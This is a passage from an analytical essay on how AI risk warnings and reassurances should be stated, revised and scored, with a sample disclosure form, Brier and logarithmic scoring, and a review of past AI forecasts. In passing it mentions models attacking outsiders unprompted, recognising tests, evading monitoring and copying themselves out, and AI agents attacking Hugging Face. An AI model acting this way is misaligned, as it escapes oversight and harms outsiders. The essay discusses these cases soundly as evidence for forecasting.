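The claim that only experts notice overstatement is weaker. Kreps and Kriner found that Republican criticism of the COVID-19 projections had little effect, because people expected it. But support for using the models fell by 13 percent when participants read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged them. People seem to pay attention to critics from the side they expected to agree. An exaggerated AI warning is therefore most vulnerable to criticism from other researchers who fear AI, who are also the people most likely to spot the exaggeration.

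Nobody has run these experiments on legislators, so the campaigners could be right about that audience. But a speaker can be uncertain about the risk and still make a firm request. They could say, "The chance may be as low as 3 percent or as high as 20, and at either figure Congress should put outside evaluators in these companies this year." This works whenever the whole range is above the threshold at which the precaution is worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, that threshold was 0.4 percent for evaluators and 10 percent for a six-week delay. Someone with a range of 3 to 20 percent can therefore demand evaluators without qualification but cannot honestly do the same for the delay.

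### A form for warnings and reassurances

The table shows two common statements about AI, rewritten so that listeners can use them now and check them later. The original statements are "there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years" and "we rate this model's risk as low". Model X, the speakers and the added figures are invented.

| | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | AI systems cause the deaths of more than a billion people | Model X, acting against its developer's instructions, causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
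| **Probability** | About 10 percent, with a plausible range of 3 to 20 | About 0.1 percent, and at most 0.3 |
| **Period** | January 2027 to December 2036 | From release until 30 June 2027 |
| **Conditions** | Companies keep building stronger systems with roughly today's safeguards | This version only, with monitoring switched on; stolen or altered copies are excluded |
| **Evidence** | Models have attacked outsiders without instructions to do so, and can often recognise tests. Nobody has observed the later steps, so the figure is a judgement | Minor violations in 12 of 400 tests and no serious harm. Testers found 14 of 20 planted flaws. The model often suspected a test, so the estimate depends mostly on monitoring |
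| **Recommended action** | A law placing outside evaluators in every leading company by July 2027 | Release without further delay, and keep the present monitoring |
| **What would change the estimate** | Lower if testers reliably find hidden flaws in models that cannot recognise tests; higher if a model escapes its developer's control for more than a day | Higher after any serious unauthorised action in real use, or evidence that the model can evade monitoring |
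| **Review** | 1 December 2027, then yearly | 31 March 2027, or within a week of either discovery |

Filling in the form makes the warner state things that the short versions leave out, such as whether the 10 percent applies only if governments do nothing. If the warner has stated that condition, and a strict law then passes and no catastrophe follows, the warner can point out that the condition wasn't met without seeming to invent an excuse. But a speaker can abuse this by adding conditions. A warning with ten of them is almost impossible to prove wrong, so the conditions should be few and easy for a stranger to check.

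The reassurer has to admit that 400 tests without serious harm cannot establish a figure as low as 0.3 percent, particularly if the model detected that it was being tested. The rest of the argument depends on monitoring, so sceptics know to examine that. If the reassurer also drops the word "low", readers can compare 0.3 percent with their own thresholds.

Few people will read eight rows, so the first sentence has to convey the message by itself. The warning could begin: "Unless safeguards improve, there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill more than a billion people by the end of 2036, which is high enough to justify putting outside evaluators in every leading company now." This sentence includes the condition and the action along with the number because journalists may quote only that sentence. The reassurance could begin: "As long as its monitoring stays on, Model X has about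 a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster before July, so we see no need to delay it."

Stating the probability should also protect the speakers, since people who heard the odds beforehand blame them less when the harm doesn't occur.

### After a quiet period

Suppose 2027 passes without a catastrophe. If the 10 percent was spread evenly over the decade, the chance for the remaining nine years is about 9 percent, while the chance for a new ten-year period is still 10 percent. Both figures are correct, but a warner who switches from one to the other without explanation will seem to be lowering the estimate or moving the deadline. If the warner thinks most of the danger lies in the 2030s, the figure for the remaining years should hardly fall.

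When a revised forecast covers a longer period than the original, a reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell how much worse the outlook has become. *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (Murray, 2020) explains why one institute's forecasts kept changing. The institute had projected more than 179,000 American deaths by October, and then more than 208,000 by November. Part of that increase of 29,000 comes from counting a longer period. A revision should first give the new estimate for the old period and then, separately, the estimate for the new one.

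CIDRAP's *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*, a commentary from the University of Minnesota, advises people who warn of a harm against claiming too confidently that their warning prevented it. Experts often said that flu disappeared in 2020–21 because of COVID-19 precautions, but it also disappeared in places such as China where life had largely returned to normal. Such overconfident claims make people doubt the claims that experts can support. People who warn about AI risk should claim credit only for something specific, such as a flaw that an evaluator found and a developer then fixed.

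People who reassure the public should be just as restrained. If they estimated a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, saying later that "Model X has caused no disaster" adds little, because they already expected that outcome. It is more useful to report how many people used the model, what small failures occurred and whether anyone was looking for larger ones.

### After a false alarm

When a warning gives a date and the date passes without the harm, the speaker should say so before a critic does, and should separate what the forecast got right from what it got wrong. In Wellington, officials evacuated hundreds of people when forecasters expected a powerful swell. Little flooding followed, and people asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. But one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. Forecasters had been confident that the waves would be large but much less sure how they would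 affect any particular street, because that also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. A statement the next morning could have said that the waves came as forecast and explained why they caused little flooding.

Eaves and colleagues want New Zealand to publish a review after every such event, as California's emergency system does. They also want Māori tribes and community groups to help set the thresholds for future action. People who helped choose a threshold know in advance that it will produce some false alarms.

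The explanation for a false alarm has to be true, and some false alarms shouldn't be defended. If the odds were sound but the harm did not occur, the speaker should defend the decision to warn and acknowledge the disruption it caused. If somebody misread a test result, the speaker should admit the mistake and explain how it is being fixed, because field evidence suggests that people forgive a false alarm more readily when a storm changed course than when a siren malfunctioned. An AI company that raised an alarm over a model's behaviour and later traced it to a bug in the test is in the same position as the operator of a faulty siren.

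### After a miss

When harm follows a reassurance, people first need new advice. The speaker should specifically identify and withdraw the old statement, since copies will still be circulating, and tell people which precautions to take now. An explanation of what went wrong can follow within days.

That account should quote the original estimate and say whether it allowed for the outcome. Stedtnitz and colleagues' results suggest that people take bad news better when the speaker had told them it was possible. A speaker who said "no danger" lacks that protection, and rewording the reassurance afterwards to sound more cautious would add deception to the mistake. One disaster doesn't prove that a 0.1 percent estimate was wrong, but it is strong evidence that the estimate was too low, so "we always said it was possible" is a poor defence on its own. The speaker should publish the evidence behind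 the estimate, say which assumption failed and list the other reassurances that rest on it.

Often the best time to correct a reassurance is before events prove it wrong. In the table, the developer commits to reviewing its estimate within a week of either of two discoveries. British ministers had made no such commitment about beef, so nothing obliged them to revise their reassurances when a cat's death undermined the scrapie theory.

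## Scoring warners and reassurers on their records

People often argue about AI by pointing to somebody's record. Critics of the warnings say the catastrophe has not come, and critics of the reassurances say AI keeps doing things experts thought were decades away. Both observations are true, but how much either counts against a speaker depends on what that speaker said beforehand.

### What a quiet period proves

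Suppose a warner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent a year, a reassurer puts it at 0.5 percent, and five years pass without one. The warner's estimate implies a 77 percent chance of that outcome (0.95⁵), and the reassurer's implies a 98 percent chance (0.995⁵). The outcome is therefore only 1.26 times as probable if the reassurer is right as it is if the warner is right, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*.

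The last column of the table is for a listener who thought at the start that the two were equally likely to be right.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warner is right |
|---|---|---|
| **5 quiet years** | 1.26 to 1 for the reassurer | 44% |
| **20 quiet years** | 2.5 to 1 for the reassurer | 28% |
| **50 quiet years** | 10 to 1 for the reassurer | 9% |
| **A catastrophe in the first year** | 10 to 1 for the warner | 91% |

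In the fable of the boy who cried "5 percent chance of wolf", the villagers call him an alarmist after one day without a wolf, and a wolf comes on the third day. If a rival had said 0.5 percent, the day without a wolf would have favoured the rival by 1.05 to 1, and the wolf's arrival would have favoured the boy by 10 to 1. If the same forecasts were made yearly, a single catastrophe would therefore count for as much as 50 quiet years.

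Quiet years count heavily against a more confident warner. After five of them, someone who put the chance of disaster at 50 percent a year is behind the reassurer by 31 to 1. "Nothing has happened" is therefore a good reply to someone who said disaster was imminent, but a poor one to someone who said 5 percent.

Counting years also assumes that the danger is the same in each. Most people who fear an AI takeover expect it from systems stronger than today's. If they put the risk at almost nothing until such systems exist and at 10 percent a year afterwards, the years without a takeover before then are no evidence against them. That position is reasonable, but it lets a speaker postpone the test forever by always saying that the next system is the dangerous one. Speakers can avoid the suspicion that they are doing this by naming in advance the ability that a system must have before the higher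 risk applies.

With extinction, the record can only ever favour the reassurer, because nobody would be left to score the other outcome.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Forecasters who answer many questions need a way to add up the results. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, as it is for the *logarithmic score*, which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed two years later. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

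| | Warner (5% a year) | Reassurer (0.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Brier score, quiet year** | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| **Brier score, catastrophe** | 0.903 | 0.990 |
| **Logarithmic score, quiet year** | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| **Logarithmic score, catastrophe** | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| **Brier total, 19 quiet years and 1 catastrophe** | 0.950 | 0.991 |
| **Logarithmic total, same 20 years** | 3.97 | 5.39 |

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes p but says q, the average Brier score is

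p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster says, so the score is lowest when q equals p.

A cruder rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose a scorer uses the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes the risk is 5 percent can expect an average gap of 0.095 if they say so, but only 0.05 if they say zero. Under that rule, experts who think a harm is less likely than not will score better by telling the public there is no danger.

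The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare disasters. After the 20 years, the warner's and the reassurer's Brier scores are only 4 percent apart. Their logarithmic totals differ by 1.42, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 4.2 in the warner's favour.

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives a zero chance to an event that then happens. Stephen Dorrell's "no conceivable risk" from beef, taken literally, would have received this penalty, and no later success could have offset it. That may be too harsh for a politician speaking loosely. A scorer could announce beforehand that "no risk" will count as a 0.1 percent chance, which gives a penalty of 6.9 if the harm occurs.

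### Statements that nobody can score

Some claims have a date but no clear test. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes one by Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. A scorer will not know what to look for when the two years are up. The collection also includes a forecast by the journalist Kevin Roose that an AI company would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, to have created *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. People disagree about what AGI is, but anyone can check whether a company has claimed to have created it.

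A disaster would confirm an undated warning and refute an undated reassurance, but years without one can't settle either claim, because disaster could still come later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. He may not know, but without a date, listeners can't count disaster-free years as a failed prediction.

Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this "Y2K bug". Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

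The quiet start to 2000 doesn't show whether the warnings of computer failures were right, because nobody saw what would have happened without the repairs. But engineers could test the warnings beforehand by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000, and when they did, programs broke. They missed some faults, though. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in a screening test for Down's syndrome.

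The evidence on whether the spending was justified is more mixed. Italy and South Korea prepared later and less thoroughly than the United States, yet they also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary, although countries that prepared late benefited from software that others had already fixed. The programmers could have been right that the bug was dangerous and still have asked for too much money.

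By late 1999 many officials were saying that Y2K would not cause a disaster. They were right, because the repairs prompted by programmers' earlier warning were nearly finished. A scorer who recorded only whether a disaster occurred would have marked the officials right and the programmers wrong, though the programmers' warning had been right too.

Scorers can deal with this by recording the condition attached to a warning. "Without repairs, many systems will fail" becomes void if people make the repairs, and the scorer then looks for other evidence, such as clock tests or countries that did less. Scorers should also record how much action would void the warning, so that warners can't use any small precaution to excuse a failed prediction.

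### What people said about AI from 2019 to 2023

Much of the argument over AI warnings arises because people treat every alarming statement as a prediction. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and events can refute it. A policy proposal is a claim about what people should do, so a critic has to show that its drawbacks would have outweighed its benefits, judging by the evidence available at the time. An expression of concern is a claim that a danger deserves attention, and it is only as strong as the evidence behind it.

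| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged release of GPT-2, 2019** | Concern, with a precaution | Evidence that the delay cost more than the misuse it could prevent |
| **Six-month pause, March 2023** | Policy proposal | Evidence that a pause would have cost much and taught little |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | Concern | A good argument that the risk is too small to be a global priority |
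| **Strict rules above 10²³ operations, 2023** | Policy proposal | A long record of harmless models above that size |
| **AI better than radiologists by 2021** | Prediction | Radiologists still doing better in 2021 |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), named dangers such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Critics now cite this as the time a company declared a feeble text generator too dangerous to release, as if OpenAI had predicted a catastrophe rather than these more ordinary harms. Dario Amodei co-wrote the announcement, and seven years later his own company withheld Mythos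 Preview.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing the model, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. MIT Technology Review reports that the first published version was 8 percent of the full model's size. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the next largest version, which scored 6.72. A research centre on terrorism had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

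That finding is weak evidence of whether the concern was justified, because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months. Misuse after November would be a fairer test. OpenAI had also predicted in August that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish". In 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its models, which were far more capable by then, although the campaigns had not reached many more people as a result.

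In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The letter asks whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but it does not predict that this will happen or give a date. The laboratories did not pause and stronger models followed, but the absence of a resulting catastrophe so far does not refute the letter.

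The proposal had weaknesses that were visible at the time. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. If Amodei is right that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, a pause then would also have produced little knowledge. The FAQs contain one assumption that events could test, that AGI is possible and closer than many people expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," the institute wrote.

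Two months later, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and other prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability or date, so years without a catastrophe cannot count against it, and readers cannot tell whether a signatory had 1 percent or 50 percent in mind. Dangers can all deserve priority without being equally large, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

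The proposed rules are easier to fault. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, suggested strict requirements for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which it said might threaten humanity's existence if they were badly misaligned. It wanted outside audits and a promise to withdraw any model that its developer could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already published Llama 2 for anyone to download, and its largest version took more than 10²³ operations to train.

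A long record of harmless use is relevant to a rule like this. If 300 such models had each been in wide use without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the chance of a catastrophe at no more than about 1 percent per model, assuming the models were independent. An honest regulator would then raise the limit. Critics also say that Stop AI, a protest group, once demanded the deletion of every model above 10²³ operations because any of them might cause extinction, and later removed the demand from its website. If so, the group made a false claim about existing systems, which is worse than proposing a strict rule.

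### Forecasts about jobs

Several people who warn about AI have made predictions about jobs that did not come true by the date they gave. In the best-known case, Hinton said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, notes that the number of radiologists in the United States has since grown and that they are still in short supply. The investor Vinod Khosla said in 2012 that technology would replace 80 percent of what doctors do within a decade, but the number of doctors also grew.

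*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong. His advice could also have done harm, because training a radiologist takes years and hospitals that had followed it in 2016 would now be even shorter of staff.

The mistake is a good reason to doubt Hinton's next forecast about how quickly employers will replace a profession, but a weaker reason to doubt his fears of an AI takeover. Whether a job survives depends partly on laws, habits and patients' wishes, which matter less to whether a powerful system would obey its developers.

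The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions and had settled 5 by September. It counted one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted the other four as failures, including Hinton's prediction, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. With so few cases, one success in five is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. The site also selects prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

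### A search for failed predictions of catastrophe

At a conference in December 2024, Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Soon afterwards, a writer who shares the advocates' fears asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong.

Nobody sent one that met this standard. None of the published accusations that the writer checked contained one either, and they mostly treated calls for regulation as if they were predictions of doom. The search did find overreach, including the rules for models above 10²³ operations.

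This is useful evidence that failed predictions of catastrophe are less common than critics suggest, but it cannot show that there are none. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already agreed with the writer, and the writer alone decided which examples counted. The standard was also high enough to exclude campaigners who spend years implying that disaster is close without naming a date, even though many critics have that habit in mind.

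The writer accepted that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has emerged within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. Few people on either side of the debate have been willing to say what would prove them wrong.

How fair the charge would be in 2035 depends on the probabilities people gave. If a warner put the chance of such AI within ten years at 60 percent and a sceptic put it at 10 percent, its absence would favour the sceptic by 2.25 to 1 (0.9 to 0.4). If the warner had said 95 percent, it would favour the sceptic by 18 to 1. The deadline also tests only whether the technology arrives. If it arrives in 2030 and harms nobody, we can't use the writer's rule to judge who was right.

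### The critics' case in 2026

Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism of AI that advertises its power, and complains that the warners have described unimaginable risks as imminent for years. "None of that has come to pass," Jones writes. This is a fair complaint against people who did say disaster was imminent, since years without one count heavily against a confident claim. The extinction statement gave no date, so the complaint is not fair to it. Jones still calls the threat of rogue systems building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure "very real".

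Hendershott argues that Americans have heard too many false alarms about the climate, the pandemic and technology to believe a warning about AI. She lives in a century-old house on the shore, and she says Al Gore once assured people that the sea would swallow such houses. Hers is still standing, which counts against anyone who said it would be gone by now but counts little against a forecast of gradually rising risk. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has a 74 percent chance of staying dry for 30 years. Hendershott also mentions that her flood insurance premiums have risen steeply, so insurers, who lose money when they misjudge the risk, seem to think it is growing.

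Her argument may be right about how listeners behave, but judging AI experts by it means blaming them for predictions that climate campaigners and health officials made. She acknowledges that the people warning about AI "may be right about the danger".

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has a related fault. It sorts entries into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for predictions that came true, so a person with one failure and nine successes looks the same as a person with one failure and no successes. It also treats probabilistic predictions as if they were certain. I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The archive counts this as false. If Good meant 60 percent, his own rule gives him a penalty of 0.92, not much worse than the 0.69 for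 someone with no opinion who said 50 percent.

Some warners accept part of the critics' case. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. It argues that the first alarm about AI always comes too early, from the most easily alarmed person. Other people correctly dismiss it, but keep dismissing it after the technology has improved enough to deserve concern. "Always" is too strong, but the essay identifies a real mistake. Rejecting a claim about one model doesn't settle whether the same claim is true of a model released four years later, so a record should say which system each warning was about.

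### Reassurances that the technology was far away

Many people have reassured the public that dangerous AI was too distant to worry about. In 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Reassurances like this depend on forecasts of progress, and those forecasts have been inaccurate.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have forecast well.

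| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd)** | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd)** | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters)** | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| **Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters)** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

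The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

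A median of 2054 implies a 50 percent chance of a solution before then. A researcher with that median who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about 4 percent to a solution by September 2026. Todd gave 7 percent to one by December 2027, for a logarithmic score of 2.7, where lower is better. Someone who had said 50 percent would have scored 0.7, and someone who took "pure fantasy" to mean 0.1 percent would have scored 6.9.

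Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and many of them were his own. AI's scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so several underestimates may reflect a single mistake about the overall pace of progress. A review of 2025 alone by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found less underestimation. The median forecasts in its survey were almost exactly right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters especially for anyone reassuring the public about cyberattacks.

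### Being right about capability and being right about harm

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So the same people can badly misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about its effects on the world.

Whether a new ability will arrive and whether it would lead to disaster also have separate probabilities. The chance that the ability leads to disaster is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose a reassurer puts these at 20 and 10 percent, which gives 2 percent, and a warner puts them at 80 and 10 percent, which gives 8 percent. When the ability arrives, both should put the chance of disaster at 10 percent, because they agreed on how dangerous it would be and disagreed only about its arrival. The reassurer then has to start warning or find a different argument.

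Another reassurer might have put the chance of the ability arriving at 20 percent and the chance of harm if it did at 0.1 percent, because they trusted the safeguards. Once the ability arrives, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.02 to 0.1 percent, which may still be below the threshold for most precautions. Their mistake about mathematics does not prove that they were wrong to trust the safeguards.

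Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) hold a view of this second kind in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to change society slowly, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools. They told readers who came to agree with them after a disappointing model that they might have misunderstood the argument, because it does not depend on AI being weak. For the same reason, an impressive model does not refute it. Rapid economic change, or serious harm from systems that few people had yet adopted, would be evidence against it.

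A sceptic about AI progress can also warn about AI risk. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, two years before he dismissed Schmidt's forecast. Counting him only as a reassurer who was wrong would leave out that earlier warning.

The distinction applies to warners too. Fast progress supports the Future of Life Institute's assumption that AGI was closer than people thought, but it does not show that AGI will escape human control. Evidence for that has to come from how systems behave, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

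### From "hoax" to guardrails

In the autumn of 2026, President Trump appeared to abandon his reassurance about AI. On 14 September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, ABC News reported. Eight weeks later he told *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails."

Trump's position had changed less than these quotations suggest. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" post, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. In November he still thought the dangers were manageable and still worried about falling behind China. It was unclear how much regulation he would accept, according to Reuters'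 *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

The change cannot have come from a test of the "hoax" claim, because eight quiet weeks favour a forecast of zero risk over one of 5 percent a year by less than 1.01 to 1. Accepting guardrails is a change of policy, which a politician might make because of an election, new advice or new evidence. A scorer should keep the September claim open as a forecast of near-zero risk and record the November one separately. "The risks can be managed" is a conditional reassurance, and nobody can score it until Trump says which guardrails he means.

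### What a fair scoreboard would record

People who compile a public scoreboard should choose which statements to include before anyone knows how they turned out. They could include every forecast in congressional testimony about AI, for example, or ask a fixed panel of warners and reassurers the same questions each year. The scoreboard would then show correct and failed predictions in their true proportions, including the reassurances that nobody remembers.

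Publishing one's own failures is a good start. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 (48 percent) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But whether 48 percent is a good result depends on how difficult the predictions were, since a forecaster who predicts only that companies will release new models can be right every time.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be checked for expecting too little progress as well as too much. One forecaster chose five kinds of task for 2026, such as playing video games and proving theorems, and named an easier and a harder task in each, giving AI an 80 percent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of managing each harder one. If those numbers are sound, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it managed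 all ten, every prediction of progress would have come true, but the forecaster would still have expected too little.

Forecasts of small, frequent incidents can also separate good judges from bad ones much faster than forecasts of a catastrophe. Suppose a warner gives each of 20 unrelated incidents a 30 percent chance of happening within a year, a reassurer gives each 10 percent, and 6 of them happen. That favours the warner by about 22 to 1, whereas twenty quiet years in the earlier example favoured the reassurer by only 2.5 to 1. The incidents should be steps towards the feared disaster, such as an agent copying itself to an outside computer or causing $10 million of damage without instructions. Someone who judges small incidents well may still misjudge a catastrophe, but their record gives listeners at least some evidence.

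Each entry on the scoreboard should give the claim's exact words, date, probability and deadline, and name whoever will decide the result. Capability and harm should have separate columns. For policy proposals, the scoreboard should replace the accuracy score with a record of what each would have cost, what it was meant to prevent and whether anyone adopted it, so that readers can tell when a precaution might have changed the outcome. Dated corrections should appear beside the original claim, so that a speaker who withdraws a reassurance before a disaster gets credit.

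Whoever keeps the scores should also list vague statements, mark them as unscorable, and invite the speakers to supply a number. Otherwise only people who make specific predictions will have failures on record, and everyone else will learn to stay vague.

A scorer could turn a loose statement into a test. Amodei, for example, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027. Evaluators could build a large, realistic network with active defenders and no connection to the outside world, and agree with him beforehand on how much of it the agents would have to capture. If the best agents available in September 2027 fell far short, that would count against his warning. If they succeeded, he would have been right about the capability, even if no one had attacked the real internet.
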